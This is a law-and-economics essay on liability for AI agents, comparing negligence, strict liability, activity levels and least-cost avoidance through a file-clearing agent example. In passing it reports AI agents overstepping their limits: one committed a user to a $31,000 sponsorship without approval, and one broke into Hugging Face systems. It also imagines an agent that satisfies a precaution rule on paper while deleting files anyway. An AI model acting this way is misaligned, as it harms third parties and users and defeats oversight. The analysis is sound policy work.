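Ramakrishnan also objects that if nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate is the model's error rate, so the model automatically passes any comparison with them. He adds that a general-purpose agent may do things for which no sensible comparison exists. In his example, a household assistant malfunctions and burns the house down, and it is unclear whether to compare it with human housekeepers, with other assistants built on the same model, or with every agent that can control an oven.

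He would judge the developer's conduct instead of the model's. Suppose a developer supplies a model with a faulty database, and the model relies on it to tell someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. The model may have behaved reasonably given that database, but the developer may have been careless in choosing it. If courts judged only the model's conduct, the developer could escape liability for its own mistake.

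This seems right for deciding who pays. But a penalty in the agent's objective has to depend on what the agent does, and a reasonable-agent standard is useful for that. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer may have good reason to train a model to take reasonable care. He regards this as part of the developer's own duty, so the model's good behavior would not be enough to show that its developer was careful.

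### When the accident is the evidence

A victim may have trouble proving any of this. The developer knows far more about its model than the victim does, and many independent experts used to work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access to their models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a negligence claim to a jury. The jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence of what it did wrong.

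He offers two definitions of a malfunction. One is behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The other is behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or third parties. Accidentally deleting a third party's files fits the second definition better, since a firm can clearly expect other people's software to leave its files alone.

The idea adapts a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually causes. In Ramakrishnan's basic version, the jury may draw this inference but doesn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Under either version, a court needs to know less about due care before a victim can win.

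Inferring carelessness from a wrong deletion is more reliable when more developers are careless. If half of all file-clearing agents run the $40 check, the other half will cause 80% of the wrong deletions, so a jury that infers carelessness will usually be right. If nine in ten run it, the rest will cause only about 31%, and most wrong deletions will have happened despite due care. Because the inference becomes less reliable as developers improve, a developer that did build in the check needs a real chance to prove it.

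If cases were easier to win, victims' lawyers might also investigate less. Negligence suits sometimes reveal a company's internal decisions, and the bad publicity can deter it more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unfair to burden victims with good claims for the sake of that public benefit. He also points to early suits over chatbots and suicide, in which families alleged in detail that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. Victims would still have a reason to look for serious wrongdoing, because evidence of it can increase the damages. He adds that his rule, unlike strict liability, would still reward a developer for extra care when the possible harm is more than the developer could pay.

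### Charging only for skipped precautions

An impact penalty works like strict liability in one respect, because the agent incurs it however careful it was. A negligence-like penalty would apply only if the agent had left out a precaution that the designer specified:

Charge = H if the agent does harm and skipped a specified precaution; otherwise 0

H is the size of the charge. The file-clearing agent could be charged $10,000 for a wrong deletion if it skipped the ownership check, and nothing if it did the check.

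Engineers have already proposed something similar for self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets rules for the "proper response" to each dangerous situation and holds a car responsible for an accident only if it broke them. If all the cars can see each other, at least one car in any collision must have broken the rules. When one car hides another from view, an accident may have no clear culprit. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) describes the aim as guaranteeing that a car following the policy won't be responsible for an accident, since no policy can prevent every accident while other people drive recklessly. These rules assign blame, but a designer could attach a penalty to breaking them.

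A negligence-like charge has a practical advantage when the designer doesn't know how much a stranger would lose. The table shows what the file-clearing agent would do if it minimized the cost of the check plus the expected charge.

| Charge for a wrong deletion | If the charge always applies | If the charge applies only without the $40 check |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Runs no check | Runs the $40 check |
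| $10,000 | Runs the $40 check | Runs the $40 check |
| $20,000 | Runs the $90 check | Runs the $40 check |

If the charge always applies, the agent chooses the right check only when the charge is between about $2,667 and $16,667. If doing that check removes the charge, any amount above $2,000 works. This could help with the narrow range of useful penalty weights that Lindner and colleagues described. But the designer then has to set the right standard of precaution instead of the right price. A rough estimate of the loss is enough to do that here, because the $40 check is the best choice for any loss between about $2,667 and $16,667.

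If the agent can escape the charge just by running the ownership check, it has no reason to act on the result. It could learn that the files belong to the other firm and delete them anyway. A court would regard that as careless, but the designer of a reward function has to spell it out. The rule should require the agent to run the check and leave alone any files that belong to someone else. The agent also gains nothing from taking precautions that aren't on the list, however cheap. If a $1 backup would save the other firm $25 in expected losses, an agent that pays for all harm will make the backup, but one that is already exempt won't.

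Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard is the most developed list of such precautions. Yao wrote it as a standard of care for developers, but a designer could use parts of it in an objective. Besides keeping logs, the agent would:

- describe any high-risk action and get approval before taking it, where "high-risk" covers actions that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences;
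- show its sources and how uncertain it is when someone may rely on its advice;
- check from time to time that it is still doing what the user wanted.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A request for approval would probably have stopped the deal. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations, but Yao wants them to also ask when an action could harm someone else or create a legal obligation.

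A court can fairly easily check whether an agent has these features without judging a neural network. It is less certain that the features work. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to approving every request and that nobody has tested the standard in experiments or against court decisions.

For the file-clearing agent, approval might not help even if the employee read every request carefully. The employee may not know that the other firm uses the server, and the agent can't warn about a third party it hasn't discovered. The ownership check would usually reveal the problem, and the holding folder would limit the damage if it didn't. Even if the list includes the right precautions, a negligence-like charge doesn't cover the risk that remains after the agent takes them. After the $40 check, each run still carries $50 of expected harm to the other firm, which the agent has no reason to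 count when deciding how often to clear the server.

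## Does charging for all harm keep an agent from acting too often?

Suppose the company could run its file-clearing agent up to six times in a month. The first run would be worth $200 to the company because the server is nearly full, and the next five would be worth $120, $95, $70, $50 and $30. Each run includes the $40 ownership check, which is due care here, and still causes the other firm $50 of expected harm. A run therefore costs the two firms $90 in total, so it makes them better off together only if it is worth more than $90 to the company.

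| Worth to the company | Left after the $40 check | Left after the check and $50 of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $160 | $110 |
| $120 | $80 | $30 |
| $95 | $55 | $5 |
| $70 | $30 | −$20 |
| $50 | $10 | −$40 |
| $30 | −$10 | −$60 |

Under strict liability, the company pays for both the check and the harm. Its gain is the figure in the right-hand column, so it makes three runs. Under negligence, it owes nothing for the harm if it has run the check, so its gain is the figure in the middle column and it makes five runs. The two extra runs earn the company $40 but cost the other firm $100 in expected losses, a combined loss of $60. A court would not find the company negligent for making them, because it ran the check every time.

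### Why careful people still do too much

In economics, the care level is how much precaution someone takes each time they act, and the activity level is how often they act. Shavell (1980) separated the two in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* and showed that negligence controls only the care level.

Let z be the number of times someone carries out an activity, and b(z) the total benefit, with each extra time adding less than the one before. As in the model of care, x is the amount spent on care each time and p(x)h is the expected harm. The best outcome for injurer and victim together maximizes

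b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

Whatever z is, the cost in brackets should be as low as possible, so the best care level is x*, the same as before. The activity should then continue until one more time adds only as much benefit as it costs:

b′(z*) = x* + p(x*)h

Here b′(z) is the benefit of the last time the agent acts, and z* is the best activity level. In the example, the right side is $40 + $50.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and harm each time it acts. Its own profit is then the same expression, b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), so it chooses both x* and z*.

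Under negligence, the injurer also chooses x* but then pays no damages. The injurer's profit is b(z) − zx*, and the activity continues until

b′(z) = x*

Because x* is less than x* + p(x*)h, and each extra act brings less benefit than the last, the injurer acts more than z* times. The excess matters more when p(x*)h, the harm that remains after due care, is large.

A court could in principle include the number of runs in the standard of care. Shavell suggests that courts don't because they would have trouble working out both the best activity level and the actual one. An agent's logs would help with the actual level, but the court still wouldn't know what the fourth run was worth to the company, which has a reason to exaggerate its value.

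### When the victim could also do less

So far only the company has had a choice. Suppose the other firm could move its files to its own server for $100 a month. Under strict liability, the company makes three runs, which cause $150 of expected harm. Moving the files would cost less than that, but the other firm leaves them where they are because the company pays for the harm. Under negligence, the other firm expects to lose $250 from five runs, so it moves its files. Even if the company keeps paying for checks it no longer needs, the two firms together end the month $235 ahead, compared with $145 under strict liability.

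Courts often reduce or refuse damages when the victim was careless too. This rule helps only if a court considers the victim careless for staying on the shared server, and it probably wouldn't. A court would not call a pedestrian careless just for walking many miles, though each mile adds to the risk of an accident.

Shavell states that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to choose the right care and the right amount of activity. Each side has to bear the loss to choose the right amount of activity, but a payment from the injurer to the victim only shifts the loss between them. A charge that the victim does not receive, such as a payment to the state or a penalty in an agent's objective, avoids this problem.

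Which of the two ordinary rules is better depends on whose activity is more important to control. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks it will usually be the injurer's. That seems likely for most unlisted side effects too, because a firm that has never heard of its neighbor's agent has no reason to move its files.

### Blasting, tigers and tank cars

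Courts already apply strict liability to some activities that stay dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a dynamite blast whose rubble hits a passerby and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbor's hand.

American lawyers call these abnormally dangerous activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, sets two main conditions. The activity must foreseeably pose a very large risk of physical harm even if everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The first condition fits the model well because it selects activities for which p(x*)h is large, and a negligence rule is worst at limiting how much people do those activities.

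The second condition has no such basis in the model, and Shavell wants to abolish it. An activity counts as common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving, or if only one company does it but its effects are widespread, as with a gas company's pipelines. Courts have called crop irrigation, pesticide spraying, fireworks displays and dam operation common, although they have disagreed about some of them. The exception therefore covers many dangerous activities.

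His main objection is that the exception protects people because many others do the same dangerous thing. If one person in a town does something that often injures the neighbors, a court can make that person pay for all the harm. If hundreds of people start doing it, each is as dangerous as before and the total harm is much greater, but all of them escape strict liability. He finds no other country with this exception. In England, strict liability grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir burst through an old shaft and flooded a neighbor's mine. English law has no exception for common dangerous activities. He concludes that advisers to the first *Restatement*, published in 1938, invented it.

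The legal scholar George Fletcher defended the exception by arguing that strict liability suits only one-sided risks. If everybody drives, he reasoned, everybody endangers everybody else, and the risks roughly cancel out. Shavell rejects this argument, although he does not propose strict liability for collisions between two drivers. The server example shows why mutual risk need not solve the problem. Suppose both firms have the same agent and the same six possible runs, and each agent endangers the other firm's files. Under negligence, each firm makes five runs, earns $335 after paying for checks, and loses $250 to the other's agent, which leaves $85. Under strict liability, each makes three runs and ends up with $145. Both firms would therefore gain if both made fewer runs, but under negligence neither has a reason to cut back first.

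The best-known court case to use the activity-level idea is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979, a chemical company sent a rail tank car of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, from Louisiana toward New Jersey. The car leaked in a switching yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people, and the railroad that ran the yard had to spend nearly $1 million on the cleanup. The railroad sued the chemical company, arguing that shipping such a chemical through a big city was abnormally dangerous.

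The federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, wrote that strict liability is useful when care cannot prevent an accident but doing less of the activity, or doing it elsewhere, can. He thought the leak had come from somebody's carelessness with the car, so negligence was a good enough remedy. Rerouting the shipments was also unpromising, because the main rail hubs are in cities and a longer route around them, perhaps on worse track, might have caused more accidents. Shavell, by contrast, cites rail shipments of hazardous materials as a common activity that ought to be under strict liability.

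By Posner's reasoning, the agent on the shared server is a better candidate for strict liability than the tank car, because even careful use leaves a 0.5% chance of a wrong deletion, and the company can easily run the agent less often or give it a separate copy of the files. But the *Restatement* requires a very large risk of physical harm, and an expected loss of $50 in files doesn't qualify, so the doctrine would probably not help the other firm.

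Several writers want to extend it to more powerful systems. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) argues that AI is a good fit because its creators admit they do not know what good or harm it can do. Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) after an OpenAI agent broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that it was responsible. The stolen data was fairly harmless, but Porcaro thinks some risk of this kind cannot be removed.

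Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles to strict liability in existing doctrine. First, courts have usually refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Gun sellers, for example, avoid it because the danger comes from the use of the gun. This would protect a developer more than a deployer. The second obstacle is common usage. As more developers build models with dangerous abilities, building them becomes harder to call uncommon, even though the danger may be growing. A legislature could remove both obstacles more easily than a court could.

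### Can negligence reach the decision to release a model?

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. Weil thinks it is not, because a court may be unable to name a precaution the developer failed to take. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence therefore cannot make a developer liable for choosing to release a highly dangerous model, provided the developer released it carefully. If he is right, negligence has no effect on the decision to release such a model, just as it has no effect on the company's fourth and fifth runs.

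Ramakrishnan rejects the comparison. The same decision to release a model can be described as doing too much of an activity or as taking too little care in doing it. He finds the second description more natural, but thinks a court could impose liability under either. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Taking care then means keeping the drug off the market. Lord Reid, a British judge, made a similar point in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a woman was hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. She lost because balls so rarely went that far, but Lord Reid thought that a club should not play somewhere if it could not do so without substantial risk to others.

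Ramakrishnan accepts that courts ignore some activity levels. His example is a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk for little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury call it negligent. He attributes this to a social custom that lets people drive where they like. No similar custom allows a company to release a system with a significant risk of harmful behavior merely because the behavior is hard to predict. The jury also would not hear about the economists' distinction, because under California's standard instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

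He also looked for a developer that had used the defense Weil's argument would allow, that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior, and found none. In suits over chatbots and suicide, for instance, OpenAI has answered that it tested its model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. He thinks the unpredictability defense would be reckless, because a jury might punish a company for knowingly releasing something it could not control. This is useful evidence about what defendants' lawyers expect from juries, but there are still few cases, and a company that can point to some safety testing will naturally do so first.

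Ramakrishnan has the better argument about release, since a jury can understand the claim that a company should have kept a dangerous product off the market. His reply is much weaker for the shared server, because no jury would find that the company acted reasonably in clearing the server three times and carelessly in clearing it a fourth. The $70 run is much more like the scenic drive than the harmful drug. It is an ordinary act with an ordinary precaution, and its only fault is that it was worth slightly too little. Negligence law may therefore be able to stop a developer from releasing a bad model but not a deployer from running a decent one too often.

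### Benefits that go to other people

The model also assumed that the company receives the whole benefit of each run. Suppose each run also speeds up the server for the landlord's other customers, who pay nothing for it. This table applies Shavell's model to the example and compares how many runs are worthwhile with how many the company makes.

| Benefit to others per run | Runs worth making | Runs under strict liability | Runs under negligence |
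|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| $25 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $50 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With a $25 benefit to others, strict liability leads to one run too few, which forgoes a total gain of $5, and negligence leads to one run too many, which causes a total loss of $15. With a $50 benefit, negligence leads to the right number of runs, because the benefit the company ignores happens to equal the harm it ignores.

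Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer receives only part of the good. He expects this to matter especially for general-purpose models, which have as many uses as the internet. A developer might sell chatbots only to businesses, because some members of the public have mental health problems. It might also train its model to refuse more questions. If it had to pay whenever someone used information about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, its safest policy would be to say little about doses to anyone. He draws a parallel with vaccines. The cost of lawsuits probably drove some off the market despite their large benefits to the public.

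The traditional reply is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. An English court took this view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam-powered traction engine burned a haystack. The reasoning is sound if the engine's owner gets all the benefit, as in the first row of the table, but the judges did not consider an engine that also benefited the neighbors.

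In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true only if the developer receives those benefits, and Weil accepts that some go to other people. He would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes. Shavell also favors combining strict liability with subsidies when there are outside benefits. In the example, a payment of $25 per run would raise the fourth run's value to the company to $95, above its cost of $90. The fifth would be worth only $75, so the company would make four runs, which is the right number.

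On this view, a negligence rule is a subsidy, and Weil calls it a poorly targeted one. It excuses the company from paying for the $50 of remaining harm per run, whether or not the run benefits anyone else. If the remaining harm were $500, it would excuse the company from paying $500. The subsidy is therefore largest for the most dangerous activities, which don't necessarily benefit outsiders more.

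The first of Ramakrishnan's two main answers is that nobody could administer the subsidy. Setting the right payment would already be hard for cars, and general-purpose models have far more uses, many of them impossible to foresee.

The second answer is that a payment changes a company's decision only if it is tied to the particular act. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for a good purpose but could also do damage. A developer that has to pay for any damage will want its model to refuse, and a grant for AI research does not change that, because the developer keeps the grant either way. In the server example, a flat payment of $100 a month would leave the company making three runs, since the fourth would still lose money. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create a scheme of payments for particular acts, or that it should, given the expertise needed to run one. Until such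 a scheme exists, he thinks courts should avoid strict liability for activities that benefit outsiders.

Paying developers only after a court has ordered damages might be easier to administer. But the government would then in effect be compensating the victims, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason to make them win a lawsuit first.

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence excuses every dangerous act that benefits others, since a jury can still find the developer careless if the risks are too large. That partly answers Weil's complaint about targeting, at least for decisions important enough to reach a jury. Ramakrishnan concedes that mistaken verdicts and legal costs can discourage useful activity under negligence, though a judge can dismiss weak claims early.

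But Weil's proposal has another advantage, which the tables leave out. A developer that owes damages only for carelessness needs to adopt only well-established precautions. A developer that pays for all harm also gains from discovering new ones, such as a better ownership check that would allow more runs at less risk. If such discoveries are cheap, strict liability may reduce harm without reducing useful activity much.

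A narrower version of strict liability would cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave abilities such as sending email under negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but the answer is less clear for one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Drawing the line requires asking how much danger each ability adds and what justifies releasing it, which a court applying negligence would ask openly. Some dangerous abilities also let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

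A model by the economist Joshua Gans suggests that partial liability may be better than full liability or none. In the model, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), providers sell the same service to productive users, attackers and defenders. Liability raises the price for all of them, so its effects on security must be weighed against the loss of productive users who can no longer afford the service. In one version, with a single provider and fixed access to cybersecurity uses, partial liability can be best, but full liability never is if the service is worth providing. The model deals with deliberate attacks, so it applies only loosely to accidental deletions.

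The case for leniency looks weaker for accidents by office agents than for medical advice. The company gets nearly all the benefit of a clean server and pays the developer for the agent, so the developer can recover some of the cost of liability through its price. Ramakrishnan's best examples involve information that could help many people and that a few will misuse, which is a different problem from an agent deleting a stranger's files.

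### Who decides how often an agent runs?

A traction engine's owner decides how often to drive it. With an AI agent, several parties make such decisions. The developer decides whether to release the model, the deployer decides how many copies to run, and the user decides which tasks to give them. The agent decides how many actions to take during a task.

A penalty in an agent's objective can affect how often it acts. When Choudhury and colleagues penalized agents for breaking other teams' services, the agents did slightly fewer favors and did them more carefully. Penalizing all harm can also have a different effect within a task than exempting an agent that has taken care. Suppose the agent gets some reward for every folder it clears. If it is exempt from the penalty once it has checked who owns a folder, it will continue as long as the reward for the next folder outweighs the effort of checking.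 If it is penalized for all harm, it will stop when that reward is less than the effort of checking plus the expected harm. This is Shavell's result with folders in place of runs, and applying it to an agent's objective is an inference.

The penalty is much less useful for deciding whether to make a run. To skip the right three runs, the agent would need information about what each was worth to the company, but an agent usually earns the same reward for any task of a given type. Suppose the developer sets that reward at the average value of the six runs, about $94, and charges the agent for the check and all expected harm. Each run then costs the agent $90 and earns it $94, so it makes all six. Together the two firms gain only $25, instead of $145 from the best three. If the developer sets the reward at $85, the agent makes no runs.

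People at the company know more about what a run is worth, but they don't pay the penalty. They notice it only if the agent leaves work undone, and they may then switch to an agent with a smaller penalty. The charge can influence how many runs they order only if it comes out of the company's own budget.

That matters more as agents become cheaper. Suppose an employee used to clear the server by hand, with the same check and the same risk of error, at $60 in wages per run. Under negligence, the company would have made two runs, the ones worth more than $100. One run would have been best, since each run cost the two firms $150 in total and the second would have lost them $30. If an agent does the work for almost nothing, the company makes five runs when three would be best, and the loss doubles to $60. The employee's wages had incidentally limited the harm to the other firm by keeping the number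 of runs down.

Liability can restore some of that limit, but its effect depends on how the cost reaches the company. The company makes three runs if it is strictly liable and counts the $50 of expected harm from each run, or if the developer is liable and adds $50 to the price of each run. But if the developer recovers the same money through a monthly subscription, a company that has already paid has no reason to skip the fourth or fifth run.

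## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The other firm on the shared server could protect itself by backing up its files. Suppose backups cost it $15 for each run of the agent and reduce its loss from a wrong deletion from $10,000 to $1,000. With backups but no ownership check, the expected harm is 2% of $1,000, or $20, so the total cost is $35 per run. With the $40 check and no backups, the total is $90. A rule that makes the company pay for every deletion may therefore lead it to run the check when backups by the other firm would cost less overall.

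### Harm has two sides

According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the standard textbook response to an externality is to make whoever generates it bear the cost. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this overlooks half the problem. In one of his examples, noise and vibration from a confectioner's machinery disturb a doctor's work. Stopping the machinery would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase asked which harm was more serious.

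He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would end up with the same arrangement whoever was liable. Suppose a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighboring farm. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year, and three destroy $6 worth. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him another $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3.

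The same reasoning applies to the server. If the company is liable, it can pay the other firm $25 to keep backups and still expect to pay $20 for the remaining harm. The total is $45, half the cost of the check. If the company isn't liable, the other firm pays for the backups itself. The other firm keeps backups in both cases, and liability determines only who pays for them.

But bargaining has costs. Coase lists finding out whom to deal with, telling them you want to deal, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. The two firms on the server may not even find each other. If the company is liable and can't make a deal, it runs the check, and the other firm has no reason to keep backups because it expects full compensation. The two firms then pay $90 per run for protection they could have had for $35.

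A single owner of both activities could avoid this problem by giving an order instead of negotiating. Coase mentions the owner of a large building or of several adjoining properties. The server's landlord is in a similar position and could back up everybody's files at once, perhaps more cheaply than any tenant could.

Coase left fairness aside. A firm that has lost its files to someone else's software may reasonably ask why it should have had to buy backups.

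### Finding the cheapest avoider

If the parties can't bargain, a court can try to assign the loss to the party who would have taken the precaution under a bargain. Lawyers call the party who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. The idea comes mainly from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who in a 1970 book imagined a law that made an arbitrary person pay for all accidents of a certain kind. He defined the least-cost avoider as whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe to behave differently.

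If the landlord had to pay for every wrong deletion, for example, it would pay the other firm to keep backups. The answer changes if ten other firms use the server and nobody knows whose files the agent might delete. All ten would need backups, even though the total chance of a wrong deletion is still 2%.

| Precautions | Total cost per run with one other firm | Total cost per run with ten other firms |
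|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $200 |
| The agent's $40 check | $90 | $90 |
| Backups by every other firm | $35 | $170 |
| Both | $60 | $195 |

Backups are cheaper than the check for up to four other firms, after which the check is cheaper. Side effects that could harm any of many strangers will often be like the ten-firm case, because one precaution by the agent's side replaces many by potential victims.

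Backups also protect the firms from failed disks and their own mistakes, but this comparison assumes that the firms keep them only because of the agent. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) points out that if a $100 safety device prevents ten accidents of equal size, it costs $10 per accident. If the agent accounts for only a third of the reason to keep backups, its share of the cost is $5 per firm, and the total for ten firms falls to $70.

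A court would have trouble finding these figures, so Calabresi and Hirschoff designed their test not to require them. The court decides only which side was in the better position to weigh the precaution against the harm and act on the result, rather than applying Hand's formula itself. That side bears the loss, even if the accident wasn't worth preventing. They admit that this decision isn't simple either, but expect it to be easier in practice.

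Sometimes one party is better at weighing the costs and another is better at acting. For instance, the other firms know what their files are worth, while the company knows when the agent will run and can stop it. Calabresi and Hirschoff would compare these advantages. The company seems better placed here because it can find out roughly what the files are worth, and the other firms can't weigh the risk from an agent they have never heard of.

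The test also shows when a warning should shift the loss to the person warned. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Telling users the odds doesn't help them much unless they can find out whether they are at special risk and have something else to use. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or a way to identify the people at risk. If there is a way to identify them and the product is a cosmetic with close substitutes, a warned user may be the better judge of whether the risk is worth avoiding. If the product is the only drug that can save the user's life, the manufacturer is probably still the better judge.

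A warning also does nothing for people who never see it. If a lawnmower's manual says not to use it near rocks, the manufacturer may still have to pay a passerby hit by a flying rock. Similarly, if a developer warns that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, the user may be able to act on the warning, but another firm that loses files won't have read it. But someone who drives the mower down a road is using it so unusually that they can judge the danger better than the manufacturer can.

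### When both sides should take care

Shavell objects that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. In that case, only the party with the cheaper precaution should take one. The first server example is close to that case, because once the other firm has backups, the $40 check prevents only $15 of further harm.

Suppose instead that the backups are often out of date, so a wrong deletion still costs the other firm $4,000. The total cost per run is then $95 with backups alone, $90 with the check alone, and $75 with both, so both sides should take care.

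| Liability rule | Company | Other firm | Total cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Runs the check | Keeps no backups | $90 |
| Strict liability, unless the victim was careless | Runs the check | Keeps backups | $75 |
| Negligence | Runs the check | Keeps backups | $75 |

Under plain strict liability, the other firm gains nothing from backups because the company covers its whole loss. Lawyers add a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Without backups, the other firm would then bear $50 of expected harm, so it spends $15 on them. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the other firm bears the harm that remains after the check, and backups reduce its total cost from $50 to $35.

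Many courts now use comparative negligence, which divides the loss when both sides were careless. In Shavell's model this rule leads to the same precautions, because neither side is careless if the court has set the right standards. But all of these rules require the court to work out the right level of care for at least one side, so strict liability is less simple once the court also has to decide whether the victim was careless.

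The contributory negligence defense can also put the burden of prevention on the party for whom it costs more. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution and rely on the victim to spend $50. Nobody gets hurt, but prevention costs $45 more than necessary. They suggest a defense like this should apply only if the victim's precaution was cheaper than the injurer's.

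People who have never met may not know whose precaution is cheaper. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that a rule based on the least-cost avoider can then lead both sides to take too little precaution. Suppose either of two firms could prevent an expected loss of $60, one for $35 and the other for $40, but neither knows the other's cost. If each thinks a court is equally likely to blame either of them, each expects to pay $30, which is less than either precaution costs, so neither acts. A firm that did act would also protect the other from liability without being paid for it.

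Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer a fine for anyone who fails to take a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. No one can then save money by relying on someone else to prevent the accident. They compare courts with an ideal regulator, and real regulators make mistakes. Still, a designer can easily copy this approach by penalizing an agent whenever it skips the ownership check, even if no files are lost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also consider making the side that took no precautions contribute to the other side's. On the server, this would require the firms to know about each other.

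### What each party knows and can do

The developer sees how its model behaves for thousands of customers, so it can learn about mistakes that each customer meets only once and fix them for everyone. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that changing a design to prevent user error is often efficient because the maker does it once, and users then don't have to be constantly careful. If a developer spends $100,000 on an automatic ownership check that costs almost nothing to run, the cost over a million runs is 10 cents per run instead of $40. The essay reaches the opposite conclusion about deliberate misuse, because users can refrain from malice with almost no effort, while the developer would have to outwit people who adapt to each new defense.

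But the developer may not know that two firms use this server. The deployer can find out more easily, and it decides what the agent can access. The deployer can give the agent a separate copy of the files, restrict it to one folder or cap its spending. In the Davos case, a $500 spending limit would have blocked the $31,000 sponsorship. Yao suggests that the developer, the tool's provider or the deployer may be liable if an agent could negotiate and agree to payments without such limits or a request for approval. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay might share the responsibility.

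The user knows best what the task is for and can often answer an agent's question in seconds. But users can't correct actions they don't see, and one instruction to a coding tool may start a team of agents that act without asking for approval. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if the developer's design hides what such agents do, the developer can't escape liability by blaming the user for failing to step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that under current rules, the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while whoever designed the faulty memory or search component behind the error is not.

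A third party knows what it stands to lose and may have cheap ways to protect it, such as backups. But it usually doesn't know that the agent exists, and it can't put market pressure on the developer. A LawAI blog post explains that third parties, unlike dissatisfied users, can't switch to a competitor because they aren't customers.

The agent is the only one of the five present when the deletion is about to happen. It can look at the file, stop, or ask. Suppose a question takes up $2 of the employee's time, and in half of cases the employee can say exactly which files belong to the other firm. If the agent asks first and runs the check only when the employee doesn't know, the average cost is $2 plus half of $90, or $47 per run, compared with $90 for checking every time. But the agent has to recognize when to ask, and in SABENCH the models often acted on ambiguous requests without asking,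 despite instructions to ask.

If the agent can prevent the harm most cheaply, that is a reason to penalize side effects in its objective. But the candidates for compensating the harmed firm are still the people and companies who can change what the agent does.

A court may struggle to tell which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about how companies manage risks isn't public. And if a court always makes the same party pay, the others may do too little to prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this reasoning to every participant who could reduce the harm but bears none of it.

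The developer, the deployer and often the user already have contracts with one another, so they can agree on who takes which precaution and who reimburses whom. If the deployer has to compensate a third party, it can insist that the developer provide a better agent, lower the price or promise to cover the deployer's losses. Which of them a court holds liable first then matters less than whether the loss stays with the third party, who couldn't take part in the agreement. This is an inference from Coase's argument, and it is weaker for small customers who have to accept a developer's standard terms.

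### The case for charging the developer

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that developers are generally the least-cost avoiders. They choose the training data, the amount of training, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety over all their customers through the price. Others have trouble finding or fixing defects in AI systems because the systems are complex and opaque.

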